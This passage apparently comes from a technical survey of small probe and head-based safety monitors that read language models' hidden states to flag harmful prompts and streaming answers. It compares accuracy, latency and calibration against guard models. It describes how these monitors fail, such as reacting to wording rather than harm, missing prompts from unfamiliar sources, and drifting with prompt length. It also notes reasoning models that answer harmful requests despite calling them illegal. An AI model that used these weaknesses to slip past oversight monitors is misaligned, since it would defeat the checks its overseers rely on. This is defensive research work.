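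The simplest version takes the average hidden state of the harmful prompts, $\mu_H$, and subtracts the average for the harmless ones, $\mu_N$:

$$w = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}.$$

The head uses $w$ as the weights of a linear probe. A second step adjusts $w$ to increase

$$\frac{1}{n_H n_N}\sum_{i,j}\sigma\big(w\cdot(x_i - x_j)\big),$$

where $x_i$ is a harmful example, $x_j$ is a harmless one, and $\sigma$ is the squeezing function of the linear probe. With 100 examples of each kind there are 10,000 pairs, and each contributes more when the harmful prompt scores well above the harmless one. This is a smooth version of AUROC, so the head learns to rank prompts directly.

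The adjusted heads reached an average AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. Their input is a summary of the whole prompt that keeps the highest value across all tokens for each dimension of the hidden state. On the four models with ordinary chat training, Llorente-Saguer also tested using only the last token as input. Recall was 69.3% on bare prompts but 90.8% when the prompts had the formatting markers that a chat app adds. A developer should therefore train the head on prompts in the exact format the app will use.

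Llorente-Saguer also trained new heads for models that hobbyists had altered to stop refusing requests. The AUROC of these heads was within 0.003 of that of the heads for the unaltered chat versions. Recognising a harmful request therefore does not seem to depend on the model's willingness to refuse it, which is useful because small models that rarely refuse are easy to download.

On a laptop graphics card, checking a prompt took about 4 milliseconds when the head shared the model's forward pass, and 26 milliseconds when the model had to run just for the check. Three separate guard models with seven to nine billion parameters took 50 to 90 milliseconds on a faster desktop card, so a guard small enough for a phone would need less time. The 4 milliseconds is thousands of times the calculated time to fetch a linear probe's weights. That fits the earlier estimate that reaching the hidden states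 takes longer than the arithmetic, although the two figures come from different hardware.

### Larger heads and larger models

Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, tested how much accuracy a larger head adds. Each head reads every token at every layer of Llama-3.2-3B, combines the tokens within each layer into one summary, and then combines the layer summaries. The simplest head takes an average or a maximum at both steps. Another learns how much weight to give each token and layer. The largest uses multi-head self-attention, in which tokens exchange information before the head combines them.

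The table gives F1 scores. In the last column, the heads were trained on WildGuardMix and tested on ToxicChat. WildGuard, a guard model with seven billion parameters, was also trained on WildGuardMix data.

| Monitor | Trained parameters | ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix to ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pooling | 3,000 | 73.5% | 82.8% | 53.3% |
| Learned weights | 100,000 | 80.5% | 86.0% | 64.8% |
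| Self-attention | 35 million | 84.5% | 88.6% | 72.9% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | – | 88.9% | 70.8% |

The self-attention head nearly matched WildGuard on WildGuardMix and did slightly better on ToxicChat. At 16 bits per parameter it takes up 70 MB, which is large for a head but far less than the 3.5 GB WildGuard would need even at 4 bits. The learned-weights head scored two or three points lower on WildGuardMix but has 350 times fewer parameters. It would probably suit a phone better, unless the app must handle unfamiliar kinds of prompt, where the gap was eight points.

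Meyoyan and Del Corro also list results for MULI, a monitor that reads only the output scores for the first word of the answer. It reached 77.8% on ToxicChat and 83.8% on WildGuardMix, better than fixed pooling on both. A runtime that does not expose its layers but returns output scores for the whole vocabulary could therefore support a fairly good monitor.

A polynomial head is another way to go beyond a linear probe. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with an ordinary linear probe on the average hidden state $z$, then add terms of increasing degree:

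$$s_n(z) = b + w\cdot z + \sum_{k=2}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r}\cdot z)^k.$$

The squared terms let the head respond to combinations of two numbers in the hidden state, the cubed terms to combinations of three, and so on. Training adds one degree at a time and leaves the earlier terms fixed, so the head still works if the app stops after any degree. The app can stop once the score is clearly high or low. With a cutoff of 0.1, it would stop at 0.04 or 0.97 but compute another degree at 0.4.

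Oldfield and colleagues trained polynomial heads on about 87,000 WildGuardMix prompts, using four models that ranged from Llama-3.2-3B to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. For some models and categories of harm, the heads were up to 10% more accurate than a linear probe and up to 6% more accurate than a neural network with the same number of parameters. Their overall claim is more modest, that polynomial heads "compete with or outperform" networks of equal size. Stopping early preserved nearly all the accuracy and required little more computation on average than a linear probe.

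That saving would hardly matter on a phone. With the 2,048-number hidden state used in the earlier estimates and $R = 64$, each extra degree needs about 131,000 parameters. Four extra degrees take up about 1 MB, which the assumed phone fetches in 17 microseconds. Early stopping is more useful on a server that checks thousands of prompts at once.

A monitor's score can depend heavily on the test set. *Safety Beyond the Interface* reports F1 scores of 99.1% on WildJailbreak, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0 for a network that reads the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token. The WildJailbreak test left out all the jailbreaks and used only direct requests, because the aim was to classify what the user wanted. BeaverTails labels harm in answers rather than prompts.

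Assuming equal numbers of harmful and harmless items in each test set, the precision and recall in the same paper imply false-positive rates of about 0.3% on WildJailbreak, 15% on BeaverTails and 13% on AEGIS 2.0. A head with an F1 in the low eighties can therefore still flag about one harmless item in seven. WildGuard, a much larger guard model, scored 84.4% on BeaverTails and 81.9% on AEGIS 2.0, according to results the paper copied from other papers, so the head was about as good on those two collections. Both would annoy users if they blocked everything they flagged.

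### The objection that heads learn wording

A head can score well on all these tests without detecting harm if the harmful prompts share a style that the harmless ones lack, because it can detect the style instead. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that this usually happens, and support the claim with controls on models from 4 to 72 billion parameters.

They began with the usual experiment. They paired a collection of harmful prompts with a collection of harmless ones, trained a support vector machine on the last token's hidden state at the last layer, and tested it on held-out prompts from the same two collections. Accuracy was above 98% for every combination.

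The next experiment tested the same trained heads on new harmful prompts. Each head had learned from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and one of two sets of harmful questions. Most heads caught very few of the prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests they had not seen. The best results were 31% on HarmBench and 43% on AdvBench, while random guessing would have caught about half. One head on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model caught none of the HarmBench prompts and 1% of the AdvBench ones.

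To test whether the hidden states were needed, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only counts of words and short word sequences. Such a classifier estimates how common each word or sequence is in harmful and harmless prompts, then multiplies the estimates as if they were independent. On prompts from the collections used in training, accuracy ranged from 84% to 100%, with most results above 95%. Wording alone is therefore enough to do well on those tests. The comparison didn't include unfamiliar collections, so word counts might not do as well as hidden states on new prompts.

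The paper's most informative control changes the meaning of a prompt while keeping its form. GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each request with something innocent, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A monitor that detects harm should let the new prompts through, but the heads flagged between 63% and 92% of them.

GPT-4o then rephrased some of the harmless prompts to keep their meaning but remove the original sentence pattern. The heads now flagged at most 17% of these, and almost none on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Since both versions were harmless, the difference must come from the wording. The rephrasing could have changed the style in other ways, perhaps making the prompts more like the harmless training set, but the heads would still be responding to style.

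Individual words also set off false alarms. XSTest contains harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Wang and colleagues found false-positive rates of 40% to 80% on these questions. Such a monitor could well flag the request from the earlier example, in which a user is locked out of their own car.

The harmful prompts in the basic experiment were mostly questions, while the harmless prompts, from Alpaca, were instructions. A head could separate the two sets by flagging questions and passing instructions. It would then miss the harmful instructions in AdvBench, which is close to what happened. This explanation is a guess, but it would account for results so much worse than chance.

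Other experiments contain similar shortcuts. Llorente-Saguer noticed that every AdvBench prompt ended with a full stop, while almost no Alpaca prompt did. A classifier that used only the final punctuation mark reached an AUROC above 0.99, higher than the average for the heads. Llorente-Saguer therefore removed final punctuation from all prompts before training. Without this step, the heads could have scored well by detecting full stops rather than unsafe requests.

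Mia and colleagues' head also seems to rely partly on surface features of the prompt. After only the first layer of the model, it detected every prompt from eight of the nine jailbreak methods, but only 50% to 53% of plain harmful requests. The model has done little processing by then, so the head is probably recognising the unusual vocabulary, format or length of a jailbreak. Their collected data contain examples of all nine methods, so the tests probably measured how well the head recognises new prompts from familiar methods. A filter like this could be useful against attacks that people copy from the internet, but it gives little assurance against methods invented later.

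### How well the reply holds up

Llorente-Saguer's tests on prompts from new sources are the best reply to Wang and colleagues. Llorente-Saguer trained the heads only on AdvBench and Alpaca. The heads separated harmful HarmBench requests from unseen Alpaca prompts with an average AUROC of 0.961, and from XSTest prompts with an average of 0.979. For harmful requests from JailbreakBench, also a new source, the figures were 0.962 and 0.975.

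XSTest was easier for these heads than Alpaca, though it should have been harder if they relied mainly on alarming words. XSTest isn't easy for every monitor. At a 1% false-positive rate, ShieldGemma, a guard model with nine billion parameters, caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, but only 15% to 31% when they came from XSTest.

Both papers used Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, and each found much the same pattern in every family it tested, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Their training data differed more. AdvBench and Alpaca both consist of instructions, so a head cannot separate them just by telling questions from instructions. Llorente-Saguer also chose the best layer for each model, whereas Wang and colleagues mainly used the last layer.

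The two papers also used different measures. Wang and colleagues counted right and wrong verdicts at a fixed threshold, while the other paper reported AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. If all the scores on a new collection are lower than before, a fixed threshold can miss nearly every harmful prompt even though the ranking is still good. A new threshold could correct this, but a bad threshold probably isn't the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues' heads caught at most 31% of HarmBench and flagged at least 40% of the harmless XSTest prompts. If the same heads produced both results, they tended to score the harmless prompts as riskier than the harmful ones, which no threshold can fix.

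Meyoyan and Del Corro's table suggests that guard models have a similar problem. Their self-attention head scored 16 points lower in F1 on ToxicChat than on WildGuardMix, and WildGuard, a separate language model with 200 times as many trained parameters, scored 18 points lower. Smaller heads lost more, up to 30 points for fixed pooling. Part of the loss may reflect a change in definition, since ToxicChat labels prompts as toxic rather than harmful.

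Llorente-Saguer's controls leave some shortcuts untested. The paper compares its heads with several simple baselines but not with a word-count classifier, so readers can't tell how much of the AUROC comes from vocabulary. Running the same heads on Wang and colleagues' "make a bread" prompts would test this more directly. Llorente-Saguer also used only single messages in clean English, and says the heads are most likely to fail on attacks, long conversations and other languages.

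A head can score well without having found the model's own representation of harm. On the same layer of the same model, Llorente-Saguer's method gives one set of weights for the last token and another for the maximum over all tokens. The directions of these two sets are about 73 degrees apart, where 90 would mean that they had nothing in common. Removing the last-token direction from the hidden states hardly affected heads that read the maximum. Training evidently finds a direction that separates the examples, and which direction it finds depends on how the head reads the prompt.

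Prompt length can also distort a head's score. For each dimension of the hidden state, Llorente-Saguer's main heads use the highest value across the prompt's tokens. Tokens added at the end of a prompt can raise these maximums but never lower them, because the hidden states of earlier tokens stay the same. Text added at the start also changes the hidden states of the tokens after it, so it can move the maximums either way. If a value varied between tokens like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, its expected maximum would be about 1.5 over 10 tokens and 2.5 over 100. A user who adds a long, polite explanation after a 10-token request therefore changes the head's input. Whether the score rises or falls depends on the head's weights. A threshold that suits short prompts may be wrong for long ones, so a developer should check the false-positive rate separately for harmless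 prompts of different lengths.

### Model size, layers and training data

Monitors seem to flag unsafe requests nearly as well on small local models as on larger ones. SIREN's average F1 differs by about one point between the 0.6-billion and eight-billion-parameter models. Llorente-Saguer tested chat versions of Qwen3.5 at four sizes, using the simple difference of averages. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 82% at 0.8 billion parameters, 87% at 2 billion, 91% at 4 billion and 89% at 9 billion. AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00 at all four sizes.

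The heads that Wang and colleagues tested also did poorly on new prompts, even on larger models. After training on one of the sets of harmful questions, heads on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters caught 11%, 31% and 21% of HarmBench prompts. An app maker choosing a local model can base the choice mostly on factors other than the monitor.

The layer a head reads can matter more than the size of the model. Mia and colleagues' head on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 caught 53% of direct HarmBench requests after the first layer, 93% after the eleventh and 99.5% from the seventeenth to the last. On Vicuna, recall peaked at 93.5% about three-quarters of the way through the layers and fell to 88.5% at the last. Jiao and colleagues also found that linear probes on the middle layers of Qwen3-4B beat those on the final layer. *Safety Beyond the Interface* used only the final layer,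 so an earlier one might have given better accuracy without extra computation.

The best depth also depends on how the head reads the tokens. On the Qwen2.5 models, Llorente-Saguer's heads that read the maximum over all tokens had an AUROC below 0.80 at most depths, from layer 2 to layer 20 of 24. On the chat version of the same model, however, a head that read the last token with chat formatting reached 0.991 at layer 12. Copying a layer number from another paper is therefore risky, and testing every layer on a small validation set takes little compute.

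In Llorente-Saguer's experiments, the simple difference of averages improved little beyond 50 examples of each class, while the adjusted version was still improving at 100. A developer would probably gain more from adding variety than from adding more examples of the same kind. Useful additions include harmless questions with alarming words and harmless requests in the same sentence patterns as the harmful ones. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that, without such examples, a head can classify requests by sentence pattern alone. Variety also has limits. WildGuardMix combines several sources and many kinds of harm, but the heads trained on it still lost 16 to 30 points on ToxicChat.

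### High AUROC and missed requests

Several of these heads have an AUROC close to 1, so AUROC barely distinguishes them. Llorente-Saguer compared monitors on the same prompts and also measured recall with the threshold set to give a 1% false alarm rate. Latent Guard, in the table below, is an earlier monitor that reads hidden states.

| Monitor | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
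| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Llorente-Saguer's head, average of 12 models | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion parameters | 0.939 | 30.4% |

WildGuard's AUROC is only 0.016 higher than the head's, but it misses 1 harmful prompt in 250, while the head misses 1 in 5. ShieldGemma misses more than two-thirds of harmful prompts despite a good AUROC. Two of the three guard models clearly beat the head, so the case for using the head on a phone depends on it needing fewer resources. A seven-billion-parameter guard would often be larger than the local model it protects.

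The average also obscures the head's lower recall on harmful prompts from unfamiliar sources. With Alpaca as the harmless set, the head caught 87% of harmful prompts from AdvBench, the source it had trained on, but 60% from HarmBench and 65% from JailbreakBench. Recall was therefore more than 20 points lower on the unfamiliar sources, while AUROC was only about 0.03 lower, at 0.961 for HarmBench and 0.963 for JailbreakBench compared with 0.992 for AdvBench.

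Even these recall figures may be a little too high, because Llorente-Saguer set the threshold on the same harmless prompts used to measure the false-positive rate. An app maker has to set it before seeing the prompts that users send. The test had only 750 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate means seven or eight false alarms, and a few unusual prompts could shift the threshold enough to change the recall noticeably.

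The head's rates are almost the same as those in the earlier worked example, where only about 7% of flags were correct. An app that blocks requests outright would need a false-positive rate closer to 0.1%, and these experiments are too small to measure recall reliably at that level. By the formula in Gao's paper, certifying a false-positive rate of 0.1% takes at least 2,995 harmless prompts, even if none of them triggers the monitor.

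## Experiments on scoring an answer while it is being written

Unlike a head that checks only the prompt, a head that runs on each new token's hidden state can respond to what the model writes. But it has to score an unfinished text, and every token is another chance of a false alarm.

### From one token to an alarm

The monitor runs inside the decoding loop. At each step, the runtime passes a hidden state to the head, which turns it into a raw score. The monitor combines this score with earlier ones, usually in a moving average, and compares the result with the threshold. If it is below the threshold, the app shows the token and the loop continues.

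*AERIC* gives each new raw score a weight of 0.3 in its running average. Its alarm threshold for Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, is 1.39. If the average is 0 and one token scores 4, the average rises to 1.2, which is below the threshold. If the next token also scores 4, the average reaches 2.04 and the monitor raises an alarm.

After an alarm, the app can stop the answer, add a warning, or have the model write a new version. Stopping is simple, but the user may already have read the start of the harmful passage. The app can reduce this risk by holding back the newest tokens. At 30 tokens per second, holding back 16 tokens delays the text by about half a second.

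Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested blocking and rewriting on models that had become less safe after harmless fine-tuning. The most reliable method was to block the finished answer whenever a probe flagged it. On a 14-billion-parameter model, this cut the average success rate of jailbreaks from 50% to about 4%. Rewriting worked best on the larger models, which is discouraging for its use on phones.

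### Labels for unfinished answers

Most datasets label a whole answer as safe or unsafe, but a head that scores every token should learn where the harm begins. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a monitor on labels for single tokens as well as whole answers. In their dataset, FineHarm, a language model labels each sentence, and every content word in a harmful sentence counts as harmful. The monitor reached a macro F1 above 95% after seeing, on average, the first 18% of an answer's tokens.

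The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), by Ant Group's Sing Team, says the team inspected these labels by hand and found many errors. The report also notes that most unsafe answers in existing datasets turn harmful near the start. On such data, a head can score well early in the answer by reacting to the question, so the 18% figure may not hold for answers that turn harmful halfway through.

Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses labels that take more compute to produce. To label one position in an answer, its developers had a model continue the text several times from that point. They based the label on the share of continuations that became unsafe, and a language model then checked it. Assuming ten continuations per token, a 200-token answer would need 2,000 continuations, each of which also has to be judged.

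SingProbe, the Sing Team's own monitor, learns from whole-answer labels. Cunningham and colleagues had already done this by giving more weight to the tokens with the highest scores. The Sing Team argues that high scores are mostly noise early in training, so this method can amplify mistakes. SingProbe therefore gives token $t$ the weight

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\beta p_t/T}}{\sum_{s} e^{\beta p_s/T}}, \qquad \beta = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\mathrm{std}(p)}{\tau}\right),$$

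where $p_t$ is the head's current estimate of the probability of harm, $\mathrm{std}(p)$ measures how widely these estimates vary, and $T$ and $\tau$ are constants. While the estimates are all similar, $\beta$ is close to 0 and every token counts equally. As they spread out, $\beta$ rises towards 1 and the most suspicious tokens count more.

The team compared these training methods using the same data, local model and type of head. It measured token-level AUROC, which shows how well a head ranks single tokens rather than whole answers. Weighting all tokens equally gave an average of 0.923, while Cunningham and colleagues' method and SingProbe's both gave 0.948. Concentrating on suspicious tokens clearly helped. SingProbe's refinement made almost no difference on this measure, but it raised the average F1 for whole answers from 86.5% to 87.3%.

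A head can recognise harmful answers well but locate the harm less accurately. *PlugGuard* has 20 million parameters and is trained with a loss that keeps its scores consistent with a rule that stops an answer as soon as it becomes harmful. The Sing Team reproduced the method under its other name, Kelp. Kelp had the highest AUROC for whole answers (0.991) but the lowest token-level AUROC of the heads tested (0.919).

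### Agreement with separate guards

In *Stop Early, Spend Less*, Shu, Li and Xue (2026) trained small probes that score every token from a single middle layer. They report that such a probe reproduces most of a strong guard model's decisions, and describe it as a low-compute substitute that favours speed over accuracy. Agreement with a guard is a limited test, since a probe that reproduced the guard's mistakes would also score well.

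The probe needs less than a millisecond per token. On the phone assumed in the earlier estimates, where the model takes 10 milliseconds per token, a full millisecond would add 10% to that time. *PlugGuard* reports less than half a millisecond, but its 20 million parameters would take up 40 MB at 16 bits each.

SingProbe produces ten scores per token. Eight classify the intent of the request, one estimates whether the answer is unsafe, and one estimates whether it contains false statements. All come from one small attention network that reads three layers. According to inclusionAI's *Ling3-SingProbe*, the model card for one version, the head for Ling-3.0-tiny has 3.22 million parameters, or about 6.4 MB at 16 bits per parameter.

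The *SingProbe Technical Report* gives this head an average F1 of 85.1% on eight sets of labelled answers, and the head for the larger Ling-3.0-flash 87.3%. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate guard model with eight billion parameters, scored 84.9% in its stricter mode, about the same as the smaller head.

The smaller head did worse when its local model wrote the answers. These answers had no labels, so the team compared each monitor's verdicts with the majority vote of the other three. On Ling-3.0-tiny, SingProbe agreed with the majority on 81% of answers, while the other monitors did so on 87% to 88%. On Ling-3.0-flash, each of the four monitors agreed with the majority on 96% to 97% of answers. A majority vote can be wrong, and it penalises a monitor that detects a problem the others miss. Still, the smaller model's result is more relevant to phones, and it is less encouraging than the benchmark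 scores.

The team also judged the intent of each request only after the answer was written, by averaging the intent scores over the answer, which could be up to 512 tokens long. Developers who want an app to refuse before the answer starts would need to test the head at the end of the prompt.

False alarms were rare on five collections of harmless questions. The *SingProbe Technical Report* says the smaller head wrongly flagged an average of 0.04% of answers, while inclusionAI gives 0.07%. Four of the five collections contain mathematics, programming or elementary science questions, whose answers seldom resemble harmful ones. On the fifth, a set of general instructions, the rate was 0.14%. False alarms are likely to be more common in an app that answers questions about medicines or self-defence.

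On a server running Ling-3.0-flash, SingProbe increased the time between tokens by less than 0.5%, and by 0.18% with a single user. The supplied software works with SGLang and vLLM, which are both server programs, so an app maker would have to adapt it for a phone.

A monitor that read only the final layer detected unsafe answers during generation with an AUROC of 0.977, compared with 0.982 for one that read three layers. Reading one layer would probably be better on a phone, where reading each extra layer can add a delay.

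### Raising the alarm before the harm

*AERIC* tries to flag an answer before it turns harmful, including when the harm is implicit, such as bad medical advice in a kind tone. It combines three scalar heads, each of which produces a single number:

$$g_t = f_t - a\,c_t + b\,r_t.$$

The hazard score $f_t$ comes from a head trained on FineHarm to predict whether harm will begin within the next 16 tokens. The support score $c_t$ measures signs of a safe answer, such as calming language or a refusal, and lowers the total. The drift score $r_t$ comes from a head trained on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt. This head subtracts a summary of the prompt from the current hidden state and learns to score the unsafe answer higher. The constants $a$ and $b$ weight the support and drift scores.

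The three heads have only 387 trained parameters because each takes a 128-number summary as input. The fixed matrices that produce the summary take up far more space, about 6 MB for Qwen3-8B at 32 bits per number.

On Harmful Advice, a collection of good and bad advice, the hazard score alone had an AUROC of 0.687. Adding the support score raised it to 0.843, and then adding the drift score raised it to 0.858. The hazard head apparently gives high scores to firm but sensible advice, and the support head corrects for this. On DiaSafety, where the danger of a reply depends on the conversation, all three heads together reached only 0.714. The four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 0.822 on Harmful Advice and 0.683 on DiaSafety. *AERIC* scored higher on both, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

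The researchers also measured how soon each monitor raised an alarm on harmful requests. The models' instructions told them to answer directly, without refusing.

| Requests and local model | *AERIC* alarm by token 8 | *AERIC* alarm by token 64 | Qwen3Guard-Stream alarm by token 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| HarmBench, Gemma 4 E4B | 34.4% | 46.6% | 32.8% |
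| SocialHarmBench, Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 7.2% |
| SocialHarmBench, Gemma 4 E4B | 67.6% | 73.6% | 29.6% |

The comparison favours *AERIC*. Its threshold allowed alarms on up to 10% of the safe answers in its calibration data, while Qwen3Guard-Stream ran at its standard settings, which may allow far fewer false alarms. The test also counted any alarm on a harmful request as a success, even if the answer was harmless. If a model refused despite its instructions, a guard that correctly raised no alarm was marked wrong.

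Most of the alarms came within the first eight tokens of the answer, so the heads may be reacting mainly to the request. A head at the end of the prompt could do that before the answer begins. Answers that start safely and turn harmful later would better test whether the heads can flag harm before it appears.

The Sing Team built SingStreamBench, a test with 210 hand-checked examples. Some add harmless background before the harmful part of an answer, and others pair a harmful question with a refusal. SingProbe's token-level AUROC was 0.960 on Ling-3.0-flash, compared with 0.890 for the best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. However, the team designed both the test and the SingProbe head. On FineHarm, which comes from other researchers, the two monitors tied at 0.955.

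Another experiment in the *SingProbe Technical Report* supports more directly the idea that the probe anticipates unsafe text. The team collected 500 questions, each with the beginning of an answer that was still safe. They recorded SingProbe's score at the last token and had the model continue each answer eight times. About 2% of the continuations became unsafe when the score was in the lowest range, and 43% when it was in the highest. But 350 of the 500 beginnings came from unsafe exchanges, and the hidden state also reflects the question, so some of this predictive power may come from recognising risky questions.

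A threshold that allows 10% false alarms is too low for most apps. If 1 request in 1,000 is risky, fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct. Recall also fell on new data. With Qwen3-8B, *AERIC* caught 90% of harmful answers within 16 tokens on the calibration data, but it raised an alarm that early on only 59% of HarmBench requests. The researchers did not measure false alarms on harmless requests from a new source, so the rate there could be well above 10%.

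The added delay was about 27 milliseconds over an answer of up to 64 tokens on a workstation graphics card. Of the two local models, only Gemma 4 E4B is a plausible choice for a phone.

### Two other places to attach a head

Qwen3Guard-Stream attaches its token-level heads to a separate guard model, which reads the text as the local model writes it. Like other guards, it works with any local model, as long as the text is streamed to it.

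The drawback is that the phone must run a second model that keeps pace with the first. At 4 bits per parameter, the four-billion-parameter version takes up 2 GB. On the assumed phone, fetching its weights takes 33 milliseconds, compared with 10 for the 1.2-billion-parameter local model. Checking every token separately would slow the answer from 100 tokens per second to about 23. If the guard read eight tokens at a time, it could fetch its weights once for all eight and the speed would be about 70 tokens per second, but an alarm could come up to seven tokens later.

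Some local models have a small extra layer that drafts tokens to speed up decoding. *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) turns this layer into a classifier. The layer normally combines the main model's last hidden state with the vector for the newest token. The method replaces that token's vector with a trained one, runs the layer, and applies a linear probe to the output. It can repeat this up to five times, with a different trained vector each time.

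The classifier needs about 16,000 to 20,000 trained parameters per task, or roughly 8,000 with only one vector. The drafting layer already keeps a record of all the text so far, so the classifier can use every token without reading the text again. It uses only tokens that the main model has accepted, and it leaves drafting unchanged.

How much the classifier slows a phone depends on how often it runs, though Zhang and colleagues call the overhead negligible. A transformer layer has very roughly $12d^2$ weights, where $d$ is the hidden size. For Qwen3.5-4B, with a hidden size of 2,560, the drafting layer would take up about 46 MB at 4 bits, including the weights that combine its two inputs. The assumed phone fetches these weights in 0.8 milliseconds, while the main model takes 33 milliseconds per token. One run per token adds about 2% to that time, and five runs add about 11%. Five runs every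 16 tokens would add less than 1%.

On Qwen3.5-4B, the five-vector version detected reasoning that was going in circles with 89% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that read only the last token was almost as accurate, at 87.5%. On a multilingual set of 500 safe and unsafe test prompts, speculative probing reached 76.2%, a head modelled on Kramár and colleagues' highest-token design reached 80.5%, and an eight-billion-parameter Qwen guard reached 74.5%. Each of these three figures has a margin of error of almost four percentage points.

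Speculative probing generalised better to unfamiliar prompts. On Qwen3.5-9B, a two-vector version trained on the multilingual set scored 79% on WildGuardMix, while the highest-token head fell to 69%. None of the four tasks involves judging whether an answer is harmful, so it is still unknown how useful the method is for stopping unsafe answers. Heads on MiniCPM4.1-8B, whose developers added the drafting layer after training the model, were less accurate on most tasks.

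### False alarms over a whole answer

If a monitor flags 0.1% of harmless tokens and each check is independent, Gao's calculation gives at least one false alarm in about 18% of harmless 200-token answers ($1 - 0.999^{200}$). In practice, false alarms tend to come in runs, because the hidden states of neighbouring tokens reflect nearly the same earlier text and a moving average carries over most of its previous value. An average answer contains 0.2 wrongly flagged tokens. If these come in runs of ten, there are 0.02 runs per answer, and only about 2% of answers are affected. Depending on how the false alarms cluster, the share of affected answers could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, so an app maker can learn very little about it from the rate per token.

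A developer can avoid the problem by calibrating on whole answers. The first step is to run the complete monitor, including its moving average, on $n$ harmless answers and record the highest value in each. For a target false-positive rate of $q$, the threshold goes just above the $k$-th smallest of these values, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-q) \rceil.$$

With 999 answers and a target of 1%, $k$ is 990, so nine answers exceed the threshold. A new harmless answer from the same source then has at most a 1% chance of raising an alarm, however closely its tokens depend on each other. This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. For a 1% target, the rule needs at least 99 answers, while Gao's stricter formula needs at least 299.

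The calibration answers must be as long as those in real use, because a longer answer has more chances to reach a high score.

Monitoring an answer as it is written may not require complicated methods. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues applied a calibrated threshold to an external model's score. On mathematical reasoning and deliberate attempts to elicit unsafe answers, this method performed about as well as monitors based on sequential hypothesis testing, which weigh the accumulated evidence after each new observation.

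Finding calibration answers that resemble real ones is harder. Guan and colleagues set thresholds meant to flag 1% of safe answers when each monitor was given the complete text. Their four probes flagged 2.5% to 6.8% of the safe test answers. With a 5% target, the probes flagged 10% to 19%, while two monitors that read the text flagged about 6%. Some difference between the calibration and test answers must have affected the probes more than the text monitors.

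### When hidden states do better than text

Guan and colleagues compared probes and text monitors on answers written by Qwen2.5-32B. For live monitoring, they set each threshold using the highest score in each safe calibration answer. For the harmful answers that the monitor caught, the table's point of first alarm is the median share of the answer already written when the alarm first went off.

| Monitor | Harmful answers caught | Point of first alarm | Safe answers flagged |
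|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, rolling average | 91.3% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Probe, mean of all tokens | 90.8% | 29% | 8.1% |
| Probe, attention-weighted | 82.4% | 15% | 4.7% |
| Probe, last token | 61.8% | 26% | 14.5% |
| Fine-tuned text model, 7 billion parameters | 57.5% | 16% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4 billion parameters | 94.8% | 3% | 5.8% |

Qwen3Guard-Stream caught the largest number of harmful answers and flagged them earliest. In a 200-token answer, its median first alarm would come around token 7, compared with token 29 for the rolling-average probe. The probe flagged less than a third as many safe answers as Qwen3Guard-Stream, so it might be the better choice for an app that must avoid false alarms. Comparing the two at equal false-positive rates would settle this.

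The same guard was much slower to react in the *AERIC* tests, where it flagged only 7% to 33% of cases within 64 tokens. Calibration probably explains part of the difference, since Guan and colleagues chose a threshold for the guard. They also counted only answers that were actually harmful.

The fine-tuned text model's results show why monitors should be trained on unfinished answers. The model ranked complete answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995, but caught barely half of the harmful ones during generation. Li and colleagues had warned of this gap between training on complete text and judging partial text. The rolling-average probe had a lower AUROC on complete answers, 0.971, but performed far better during generation.

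All these results come from a 32-billion-parameter model. Its weights take up 16 GB even at 4 bits, which is too large for a phone, and the hidden states of smaller models may be less informative. The size of the local model matters less for the guard, because the guard reads only the text.

Hidden states have a clearer advantage when the harmful text has not been written yet. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. Given a harmful request, such a model may write that the request is illegal and then answer it anyway. The task was to predict from the reasoning whether the final answer would be safe.

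In one study, a linear probe read the last layer at the end of each sentence, after a standard compression step reduced the hidden state to 50 numbers. Automatic judges supplied with three safety benchmarks provided the labels. On one benchmark, with a seven-billion-parameter model, the probe reached an F1 of 69% for identifying safe answers. The best text monitor in that comparison, GPT-4.1-nano, reached 52%, and random guessing gave 27%. In a smaller test with 60 examples, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students.

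The probe's advantage was less consistent on two other models, with seven and eight billion parameters. The probe still had the higher F1, but some text classifiers matched or beat it on a measure that covers all thresholds. The result may therefore depend partly on each monitor's threshold.

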